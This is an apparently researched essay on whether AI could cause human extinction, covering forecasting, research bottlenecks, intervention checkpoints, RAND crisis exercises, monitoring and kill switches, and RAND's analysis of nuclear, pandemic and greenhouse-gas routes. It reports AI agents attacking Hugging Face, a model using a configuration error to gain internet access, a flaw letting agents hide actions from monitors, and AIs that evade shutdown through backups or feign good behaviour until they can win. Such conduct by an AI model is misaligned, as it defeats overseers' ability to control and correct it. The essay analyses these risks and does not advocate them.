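Greater intelligence can make better use of weather measurements, but it can't recover information that nobody measured. If forecast errors double every two days, measurements 1,000 times finer extend a forecast by 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days, and measurements a million times finer extend it by only about 40. The real gain would probably be smaller, because errors in small features of the weather double much faster than errors in large ones, as the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1969. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead.

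A planner can often manage without a long forecast by correcting problems as they arise, as a gardener pulls up weeds without predicting where they will grow. In the weather example, an error grows by a factor of about 1.41 each day (the square root of 2). A controller that could measure and remove 30% of the error every day would keep it from growing, even though the system is chaotic. Correction can replace prediction only where the controller can detect and correct each deviation. An AI that relied on correction to steer human society would already need extensive reach, and the people it was steering could notice the corrections and respond to them.

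### Forecasting contests in 2026

As with persuasion, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In 2025 the evidence strongly supported them. By the end of 2026 AI had caught up with professional forecasters, though it had not clearly overtaken the best of them.

The fairest comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that gives the same questions to a team of ten professionals and to AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares the professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems in each season. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is so small that chance could easily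 explain it. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI.

Wilson also found that a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. This gives a small reason to doubt Karnofsky's argument from headcount, since adding more forecasters made the group worse. However, most of the extra systems were weaker, and the result doesn't show what many copies of an excellent system could do together.

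An AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. However, the cup covers only four months, and the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company calls such wins "exhibition results", though he now thinks AI is close to human performance, which he doubted a year earlier.

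A separate claim of parity is more controversial. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The human forecasts dated from 2024, and the institute used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters had worked largely alone, whereas they normally discuss and update their forecasts in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is a good one because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams.

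Some of the AI systems may also have relied on human judgement. On many ForecastBench questions they could see the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated almost perfectly with those prices (0.994). Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had reliably beaten the price it was given. That group includes the superforecasters' combined forecast, so the result is not specific to AI, but it leaves little evidence that AI foresees events that markets miss.

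How much forecasting can still improve is uncertain. Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, estimates that if a prediction market gave a 50% chance to an event that was going to happen, the best possible forecaster would on average give it between 54% and 62%. One of his estimates uses handicap chess to judge how far top humans fall short of perfect play. He admits that the conversions behind his estimates are rough, and he leaves open whether AI will bring much larger or smaller gains.

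These contests test whether an AI can predict events, but a planner must also know what would happen if it took one action instead of another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. In November 2026, experts still thought it was behind the top superforecasters on these questions. An AI could therefore predict elections as well as the best human forecasters and still misjudge how governments would respond to its own actions.

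### Waiting for experiments

A fast thinker still has to wait for the world. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl's work of 1967 inspired, describes how much a job speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If a share w of a research project consists of waiting for experiments, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

times faster. When 20% of the project is waiting, thinking ten times faster makes the project about 3.6 times faster, and thinking a thousand times faster makes it 4.98 times faster. However large s becomes, the project can never finish more than five times sooner. A ten-year project with two years of experiments would still take two years.

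Narayanan and Kapoor expect waiting for real-world results to slow AI in the areas that matter most. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but took over two decades because their mistakes could kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect new knowledge in medicine or economic policy to need experiments on people and organisations, and think societies will rightly refuse to let those experiments expand quickly.

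The five-fold limit assumes that the waiting time is fixed, but it can often be shortened. Suppose the two years consist of 24 experiments lasting a month each. If none depends on another's result, a laboratory with enough equipment could run them all at once and finish in a month. With instant thinking, the ten-year project would then take one month, a 120-fold speedup. If each experiment depends on the one before it, they can't be run in parallel, but a better theorist might need only six of them, which would cut the wait to six months. Greater intelligence can't shorten some waits, such as the five years it takes to measure whether patients survive that long.

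AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has made many laboratory measurements unnecessary, but it learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over decades. A new AI would have all such data from the start, which would help it more in well-studied fields than in those where nobody has done the measurements.

Mathematical research does not require a laboratory, and some mathematical discoveries have practical consequences. On 2 December 2026 US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said there was no evidence AI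 had cracked modern encryption. Encryption protects bank payments, software updates and private messages, so an AI that could break it would greatly extend its reach without building anything. The need for experiments therefore offers little protection in this area.

### The dispute over molecular machines

In the most extreme scenarios, an AI invents a technology that makes human industry unnecessary, usually molecular nanotechnology. The engineer Eric Drexler described this technology in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and analysed it in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed molecule-sized machines that would build objects by putting atoms or small groups of atoms in exact positions. If such machines could also copy themselves, a tiny first batch could grow into an industry, and the AI could quickly stop depending on miners, chip factories and power-station staff.

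The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that such machines couldn't work, because their molecular "fingers" would be too thick to fit around a single atom with enough precision, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs didn't need such fingers, and that the ribosomes in living cells already assemble proteins with great accuracy. Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water and make only the soft materials of life. Living cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, but not that anyone could make much harder and faster ones out of diamond-like material.

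Yudkowsky has used microscopic diamond-like machines as an example of what a superintelligence might build. In 2023 the pseudonymous physicist titotal examined the research behind the idea in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. That research consisted mostly of computer simulations, and the leading British attempt to build diamond atom by atom had ended without doing so. titotal argues that an AI would need a long programme of laboratory work, because simulations of chemistry aren't reliable enough to replace it. The computation needed for an exact calculation grows roughly exponentially with the number of electrons, so even an enormous computer must use approximations, and somebody has to check those against experiments.

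The critique is strong evidence that the technology isn't close and that thinking alone is unlikely to produce it. It is weaker evidence about what a large, automated research programme could achieve over many years. Few people have worked on the problem, and with little funding, so the lack of progress could mean either that the goal is impossible or that too little work has been done.

Supporters of the extinction claim can also drop nanotechnology from their argument and keep most of the rest. Karnofsky's copies would rely on money, hacking, human allies and robots, and Sable gains its decisive advantage through a disease before it invents anything stranger. If known technology is enough, an AI doesn't need a scientific breakthrough and needs much less time for experiments. But it would lose some of the advantage in Yudkowsky's air-conditioner example, because people understand existing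 technology, know who sells the equipment for it, and can watch who tries to buy it.

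## Who would resist, and whether they could stop it

An AI trying to extend its reach would have to rent computers, recruit workers, order equipment or break into networks. Each of these steps gives somebody a chance to notice and intervene, so anyone who argues that AI could cause human extinction has to explain why nobody would stop it in time.

### The checkpoints argument

Sceptics often say that people would have many chances to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. Its proponents accept, for the sake of discussion, that a superintelligence might one day exist and have goals that conflict with human values.

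1. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, it would have to pass several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include whether people build it at all, whether they give up control of the resources it needs, whether they fully automate the economy, whether they give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether they shut it down once it becomes a threat.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
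4. People can therefore prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to an imagined "Doomsday Computer", malevolent and tamperproof, is simply not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, pointed to a later safeguard when he asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of what malicious people might do with it.

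Swoboda and colleagues think the argument works best before a superintelligence exists. Even then, it depends on people recognising when they are about to build something dangerous, and on everyone able to build it agreeing not to. They doubt both. Large models have shown abilities that nobody predicted, and developers understand little of how their models work internally. Companies under competitive pressure also have reasons to play down the danger. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, no leading developer joined.

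They doubt that the later checkpoints would work. They argue that a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people and break into military networks, so it wouldn't need anyone to grant it resources or weapons. It could also store backups of itself in many places before anyone tried to shut it down, or become so embedded in power grids and banking that switching it off would cause widespread disruption.

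These replies mostly follow from the definition of a superintelligence. They apply much less to a system that is still acquiring money, computers and allies. The later checkpoints could work against such a system. OpenAI, for example, could still stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face by ending their runs.

Another problem with the argument is that a chance to intervene helps only if people notice it, agree to use it and have a method that works. People who miss one chance could still act at the next, but a single mistake could make them miss several. If everyone wrongly believed that an AI was safe, they might build it, let it run the economy and leave it switched on.

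### What a response needs

To use a checkpoint, people must detect the problem, find out who or what is causing it, decide on a response and have the means to carry it out. How quickly they must do this depends on how fast the AI's reach grows. If its reach doubles every d days and the response takes D days, then by the time people act it has grown by a factor of

2^(D/d)

During a week's delay, a reach that doubles daily grows 128-fold, while one that doubles monthly grows by less than a fifth. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took about a week just to find out that the agents were its own. That would be far too slow against a fast computer worm, but quick enough against an AI that had to build factories. (RAND researchers who studied extinction scenarios expect such threats to unfold slowly.)

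RAND has also rehearsed a crisis of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025 and involved 50 people. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, including seven at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The participants played the senior members of the National Security Council and had to advise the president.

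In the first round of this "Robot Insurgency" scenario, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second round, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

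The players' decisions depended most on who had launched the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both at once, but they found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

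Even once they knew the cause, the players lacked much of what they needed. All four groups wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but they didn't know which ones those were or whether the government could do it. They also wanted backups for essential services, a way to attack the agents, and a channel to Beijing already in place before the crisis. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications officials needed to organise a response. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to agents that had spread so far.

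However, RAND had written that spread into the scenario and nobody played the AI's side, so the exercises can't show who would win. They did reveal gaps in American planning, and a government could close some of them cheaply, such as the lack of a channel to Beijing.

Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), reported that governments and developers had no agreed warning signs of a loss of control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. It warned that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to report incidents, but The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* notes that no US federal plan governs what happens after a system crosses a dangerous threshold.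 China's national emergency plan of February 2025 does list AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

### Stopping an AI that has already spread

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. He argues that when it is impossible, only earlier investment in limiting what an AI can attack can protect people.

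Trying to stop a rogue AI could itself do extreme harm. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts that the United States might use alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world. One is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. Vermeer doubts that this would reliably disable the computers that mattered. The pulses could also cripple the power supplies that people depend on, and other nuclear states might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

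Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of the AI to coordinate, but the network has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown would probably fail. The attempt would also disrupt finance, public safety and industry, and leave people to hunt down the AI without the internet. The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs that compete with the hostile AI for computing power or delete it. Nobody has shown that such programs would work, and people might lose control of them too.

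Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, so prevention matters most. He deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he expects would be a better choice wherever authorities can identify specific targets. His pessimism therefore concerns an AI that is already running in many places outside its developers' control.

Developers hope to stop an AI before it gets that far. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that they are building these switches, but that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A kill switch also works only on computers its user controls.

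*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a different approach, protecting infrastructure so well that even a hostile superintelligence could do little harm. This protection would work no matter who gave the AI its aims, so it would also help against a hostile state, or a company that used an obedient AI to seize power. But it would mean securing a vast amount of existing equipment against attacks nobody has invented yet.

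### Whether other AI systems would help

A hostile AI might also face opposition from other AI systems. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that billions of highly competent AI agents could exist by the time anyone builds a full superintelligence. Some might oppose a takeover by any single agent. Cheap, fast language models could also check a more capable system's memory, output and emails for signs of malice, which would make it harder for the system to scheme while doing its normal work.

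Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to steer any of these systems well enough to keep them on the human side. The agents might instead cooperate with one another and exclude people. Kraus answers that alignment may be easier than they think and may not need to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

The Hugging Face attack offers some support to both sides, since OpenAI's agents cooperated with each other while Hugging Face's AI tools helped detect them. But the attacking agents shared a developer and a task, so their cooperation is only weak evidence about whether AIs from rival companies, doing different jobs, would also cooperate.

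AI monitors could fail together without colluding if they shared a flaw. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If half of each monitor's misses come from a flaw that all three share, at least one in 20 does. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Such a weakness could create a shared flaw, and adding more monitors wouldn't help if they all relied on the same incomplete record.

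The forum post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* discusses the optimistic view that aligned AIs could fight as hard as rogue ones, so the larger side would win. Even if the aligned AIs won, the conflict might rip the Earth apart. Having more AIs may also matter less than this view suggests, because the defenders would have to protect the food, water and power that people need, while the attacker might need only the power.

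### Whether small disasters would give warning

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable, people never realise what is happening. Intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the pandemic. Kraus finds this implausible. He expects visible disruption, perhaps including job losses, scams and bioterrorism, before anyone builds a superintelligence, and thinks public alarm could lead governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks. They also argue that lessons from an AI weak enough to test safely may not apply to the first one strong enough to kill everyone. Kraus replies that they don't explain why they expect such a sharp break between the two.

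Whether a warning comes depends partly on how patient the system is. A system with a short task and poor judgement may cause trouble as soon as it can, as the agents of 2026 did, but a system that planned years ahead would have a reason to behave well until it expected to win. A period without trouble therefore wouldn't prove that a system was safe. Still, developers build many systems, and there would be no warning only if every capable system before the first truly dangerous one were either harmless or just as patient, which seems unlikely.

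People can also get used to warnings. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) suggests damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. If so, people may find it harder to tell an unusually serious incident from the many that ended without lasting harm. OpenAI's on-call staff faced a similar problem in June, when they saw a security alert and let the evaluation continue.

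### How developers and governments reacted in 2026

Swoboda and colleagues had inferred from the response to the 2023 letter that developers were unlikely to hold back when the stakes were highest. But in September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI tightened its security during the pause and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. They also found one in Brotli, a data compression tool widely used on the web. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but hadn't released a new version.

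The pause shows that alarm can make a leading developer stop training, at least briefly. Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI chose when to stop and when to restart, and a pause by one company doesn't stop its competitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched the weaknesses they found in its production safeguards, but by late October neither organisation had verified the fixes.

Politicians reacted too. On 6 August, three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the office of US Representative Lieu posted a call for action, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). In late September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety principles. On 4 October, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI strategy. (His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.)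 According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), the force's head, Jay Clayton, holds developers responsible when their products hack websites. He suggested considering mandatory reporting, citing Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests.

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports Democrats' criticism that a task force can't replace enforceable safeguards. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes that task force's targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. The list doesn't include an AI acting without human direction.

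The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to submit its recommendations. Counted from the force's creation, that deadline falls about 200 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The government would then have to decide whether to act on the recommendations. That may be fast enough to write binding rules for companies, but the players in RAND's exercise had only a week between the first attack and the news that rogue agents had spread around the world.

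## What it would take to kill everyone directly

Even if every attempt to stop a hostile AI failed, it would still have to kill about eight billion people spread across the world, including those who hid, to cause extinction directly. RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined this scenario in their May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

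### RAND's hypothesis

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought humans were too numerous, spread out and adaptable to be wiped out. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that they then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one among a few examples couldn't prove it.

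In an earlier assessment for the US Department of Homeland Security, RAND (2024) treated AI as one hazard alongside others such as nuclear war, severe pandemics and rapid climate change. Vermeer's team asked how an AI might use those three to kill everyone. For each threat, they considered how much harm it could do and what an AI would have to do to cause that harm. The work was an analysis by three researchers, with no players, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls it a wargame.

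### The arithmetic of survival

Something that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

survivors. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Biologists call the smallest population with a good chance of lasting the minimum viable population. In 2007 Lochran Traill and colleagues combined published estimates for 212 species and found a median of 4,169 individuals, though the figures vary enormously between species. A genetic study in *Science* in 2023 estimated that humanity's ancestors once fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals and stayed near that level for more than 100,000 years. Other geneticists dispute that result. A few thousand is therefore a reasonable guess, but it says little about whether those people could feed themselves.

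An average death rate also doesn't show where the survivors are. If each person has one chance in 10,000 of living, a town of 10,000 has one survivor on average, who may never meet another. If something instead kills everyone except 5,000 people on an island it misses, the death rate is higher, at 99.99994%. But the islanders still have their families, farms and skills, so their chances may well be better than those of the 800,000 people left scattered among ruined cities in the first case. Whether the species ends depends on whether the killing reaches every group that can support itself.

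Suppose there are 100 such groups, and each has the same independent chance of being found and destroyed.

| Chance of destruction for each group | Chance that all 100 die |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Assuming that the groups' fates are independent may make extinction look harder than it is. An attacker that can reach one remote valley can probably reach others. If all 100 groups were certain to share the same fate, a 95% chance of killing each one would mean a 95% chance of extinction.

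If each of the 100 groups faces a 5% chance of destruction every year, about 36 will remain after 20 years. After a century, any given group has only a 0.6% chance of having survived, but there is still a 45% chance that at least one has. At that rate, an attacker would have to keep searching for generations.

### Nuclear war

RAND considered three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people making those decisions, or an AI might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* reports that the RAND team thinks strict safeguards prevent AI from causing a launch "at present", though this could change if governments brought AI into the decision chain.

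The team then asked what would happen if an AI launched every nuclear weapon. The nine nuclear powers have a little over 12,000 warheads. If these were spread evenly over the world's land, each would have to cover about 12,400 square kilometres, a circle 126 kilometres across, far more than the blast and fire from one weapon can reach. Vermeer adds that there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and that the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid impact that ended the dinosaurs. The team found no plausible way for such a launch to cause extinction.

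Independent research broadly supports that conclusion. Most deaths in a nuclear war would come from hunger, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight for years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues combined models of climate, crops, livestock and fisheries. They estimated that, if countries stopped trading food, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could starve more than two billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than five billion. Even after the larger war, roughly a billion people or more would still be alive two years later. Researchers at Penn State estimated in 2025 that the worst war they modelled would cut world maize production by about 80%, and that farmers could recover part of the loss by planting faster-maturing varieties.

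Researchers still disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to cause lasting cooling. In 2018, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a regional nuclear war and found much less soot at that height than earlier studies had. In 2025, the US National Academies also stressed the uncertainty at several stages between the explosions and the famine. Less soot would mean more survivors, so this dispute does little to support the extinction claim.

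The New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared island nations to find where organised society might continue after a severe loss of sunlight. They judged Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu the most resilient. New Zealand could grow enough food for its people even in those conditions. But it depends on imported fuel and manufactured parts, and Boyd and Wilson warn that society there could break down quickly without preparation. Their work makes it hard to believe that a nuclear winter would kill everyone within a few years, but it doesn't show that the survivors would keep modern technology.

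In October 2026 a commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* gave a more alarming assessment. It considered both nuclear war and AI-enabled biological weapons unlikely but capable of threatening human survival, according to bdnews24's *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity's survival by 2100* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) quotes a warning that either would "inflict an apocalypse on humanity". The commission measured threats by the years of healthy life they would take away. On that measure, killing 99.99% of people is almost as bad as killing everyone, so the commission's figures don't show whether anybody would survive.

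### Disease and isolation

The RAND team found disease harder to dismiss. They thought a pathogen could probably, in principle, spread rapidly worldwide and kill nearly everyone it infected. The main obstacle was that communities would isolate themselves once they realised what was happening, and the AI would then have to reach them some other way. The team couldn't tell whether extinction by disease was likely, but they couldn't rule it out.

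Isolation can protect a population from a pandemic. In 1918 a ship brought influenza to Western Samoa, where it killed about a fifth of the population. American Samoa, less than 100 kilometres away, quarantined ships and had no influenza deaths. Disease has also rarely driven a species to extinction. In 2006 Katherine Smith and colleagues reviewed 833 recorded extinctions of plants and animals since 1500 and found that infectious disease had contributed to about 4%, usually together with other causes. These were natural diseases, though, and nobody was trying to kill the survivors.

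Boyd and Wilson also ranked island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic, and Australia, New Zealand and Iceland scored well above the others. An island has to close its borders before the first infected traveller arrives, which is difficult if people spread the disease before they feel ill. A hostile planner could also use the rankings to identify likely refuges. Smaller groups are harder to find. Survival International, a campaign group, counted at least 196 Indigenous peoples living without outside contact in 2025, most of them in the Amazon. Many of these groups are tiny and have little immunity to common infections, so they are safe only while outsiders stay away.

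An AI would also need somebody or something to do the laboratory work. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that a much smarter system could trick a scientist into doing it, since researchers already ask AI which experiments to run. Nate Soares thinks an AI might use an automated laboratory instead. Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that either would be simple. He compares the work to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the model, and points out that drug design would otherwise be very easy. This is a strong reason to doubt that a system that only writes instructions would succeed quickly, but a weaker one if the system can run many experiments and learn from the failures.

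Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, could make isolation much less useful. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and that the natural enemies that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack them. They could then spread through the environment as well as from person to person, and a closed border wouldn't stop them. Nielsen notes that some of the scientists had been working towards mirror life and publicly gave it up.

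Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists who issued the warning thought it would take at least a decade. Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where to set limits, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on creating mirror cells. There was much less agreement about research on mirror-image molecules, which may have medical uses. Ting Zhu, who studies them at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* against stopping that work. The warning is a good reason not to assume that every biological threat would spare remote places. But nobody can test an organism that doesn't exist, so the warning rests on what scientists know about immune systems and ecology.

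### Deliberate heating of the climate

Vermeer's team concluded that faster warming of the present kind would not cause extinction, because people would move to cooler places, even to the poles. But industry can also make greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide, some of which stay in the air for centuries or longer, and the team concluded that enough of them could leave nowhere on Earth where people could live. The Sociable quotes the team as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

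Making the whole planet uninhabitable would take extreme warming. In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated that 11 to 12 °C of global warming would expose most of the places where people now live to periods of heat and humidity that the human body can't survive without artificial cooling. Some cold and mountainous regions would still be habitable, so RAND's scenario requires even more warming.

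The production would also have to stay hidden, or continue after people found it. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of a banned ozone-destroying gas had been rising for about five years. The following year, another team traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Monitoring worked in that case, but slowly. Heating the whole planet would take a much larger industrial operation, which would be easier to notice. The warming would also take time to build up, giving governments a chance to close the factories.

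The RAND team admitted it was unclear what an AI would contribute to such a plan, so the case that came closest to refuting their hypothesis about AI was mainly a finding about chemistry and industry. It shows that a means of extinction may exist, which many sceptics do not accept, but it is weak evidence that an AI could use it.

### RAND's four conditions

From the three cases, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon derived four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

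1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. the ability to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough;
4. the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

They concluded that an AI would fail if it lacked any one of these. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to.

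RAND's condition that an AI must aim to cause extinction is much narrower than the usual argument's condition that its aims conflict with ours. Bostrom's paper-clip machine wouldn't meet RAND's condition. RAND requires the aim because none of its three scenarios would reach the last survivors by accident. An AI that released a disease only to remove opponents would have little reason to hunt for a few hundred people on a remote island. It might have a reason later if its own projects spread there, but by then it would control most of the world.

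The conditions also conflict with one another. A fast attack leaves people less time to discover it, but it kills the workers the AI depends on. To have time to replace those workers with robots, the AI must attack slowly and keep its purpose secret for years.

Some accounts make RAND's findings sound more reassuring than they are. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) says the researchers acknowledged that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out" but thought they probably should be. That roughly fits their findings on nuclear weapons, but not on disease, where they reached no verdict, or on global heating, which they called a true threat. Vermeer opposes halting AI development because he thinks people value its benefits too much to give them up for such an uncertain danger. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the strongest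 greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, all of which would help whether the attacker was an AI or a person.

### When people supply the intent

An obedient AI could help a person cause extinction without having that objective itself. Nielsen bases his concern about this route on the vulnerable world hypothesis, which Bostrom set out in 2019. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn might contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing dangerous acts and at acting together.

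Bostrom counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation. Nielsen's "recipe for ruin" requires more, either the end of humanity or the death of more than about 90% of people. Killing 90% would still leave 800 million people alive, so a world could be vulnerable in either writer's sense without having any technology that could cause extinction.

Nielsen worries about how many people could use such a recipe. Suppose one person in 100 million would use it if able to. If 10,000 specialists have the necessary skill, there is about a 0.01% chance that at least one of them would use it. If AI gives 100 million people the skill, the chance rises to 63%. Nielsen doubts that safeguards inside AI systems can prevent this for long. Deep understanding of nature has both good and harmful uses, and armies, open-source developers and rival companies will disagree about which knowledge is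 dangerous.

Building a weapon can take scarce materials as well as skill, and better advice from an AI doesn't supply the materials. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed a very simple bomb was possible. As far as anyone knows, nobody outside a government has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get.

Not everyone who wants an apocalypse wants extinction. Nielsen notes that some expect to die with everyone else, while others expect to be among a chosen few who are saved, as members of Aum Shinrikyo did. Humanity would survive the outcome this second group wants.

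### Testing AI help for laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public experiment on how far AI lowers the skill barrier. The randomised trial gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to attempt five tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. Half could use leading AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with certain safety filters off. The others had only the internet. Neither group had an instructor, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

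Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). On the easiest core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that chance could explain. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (making success less likely) to 2.62 times.

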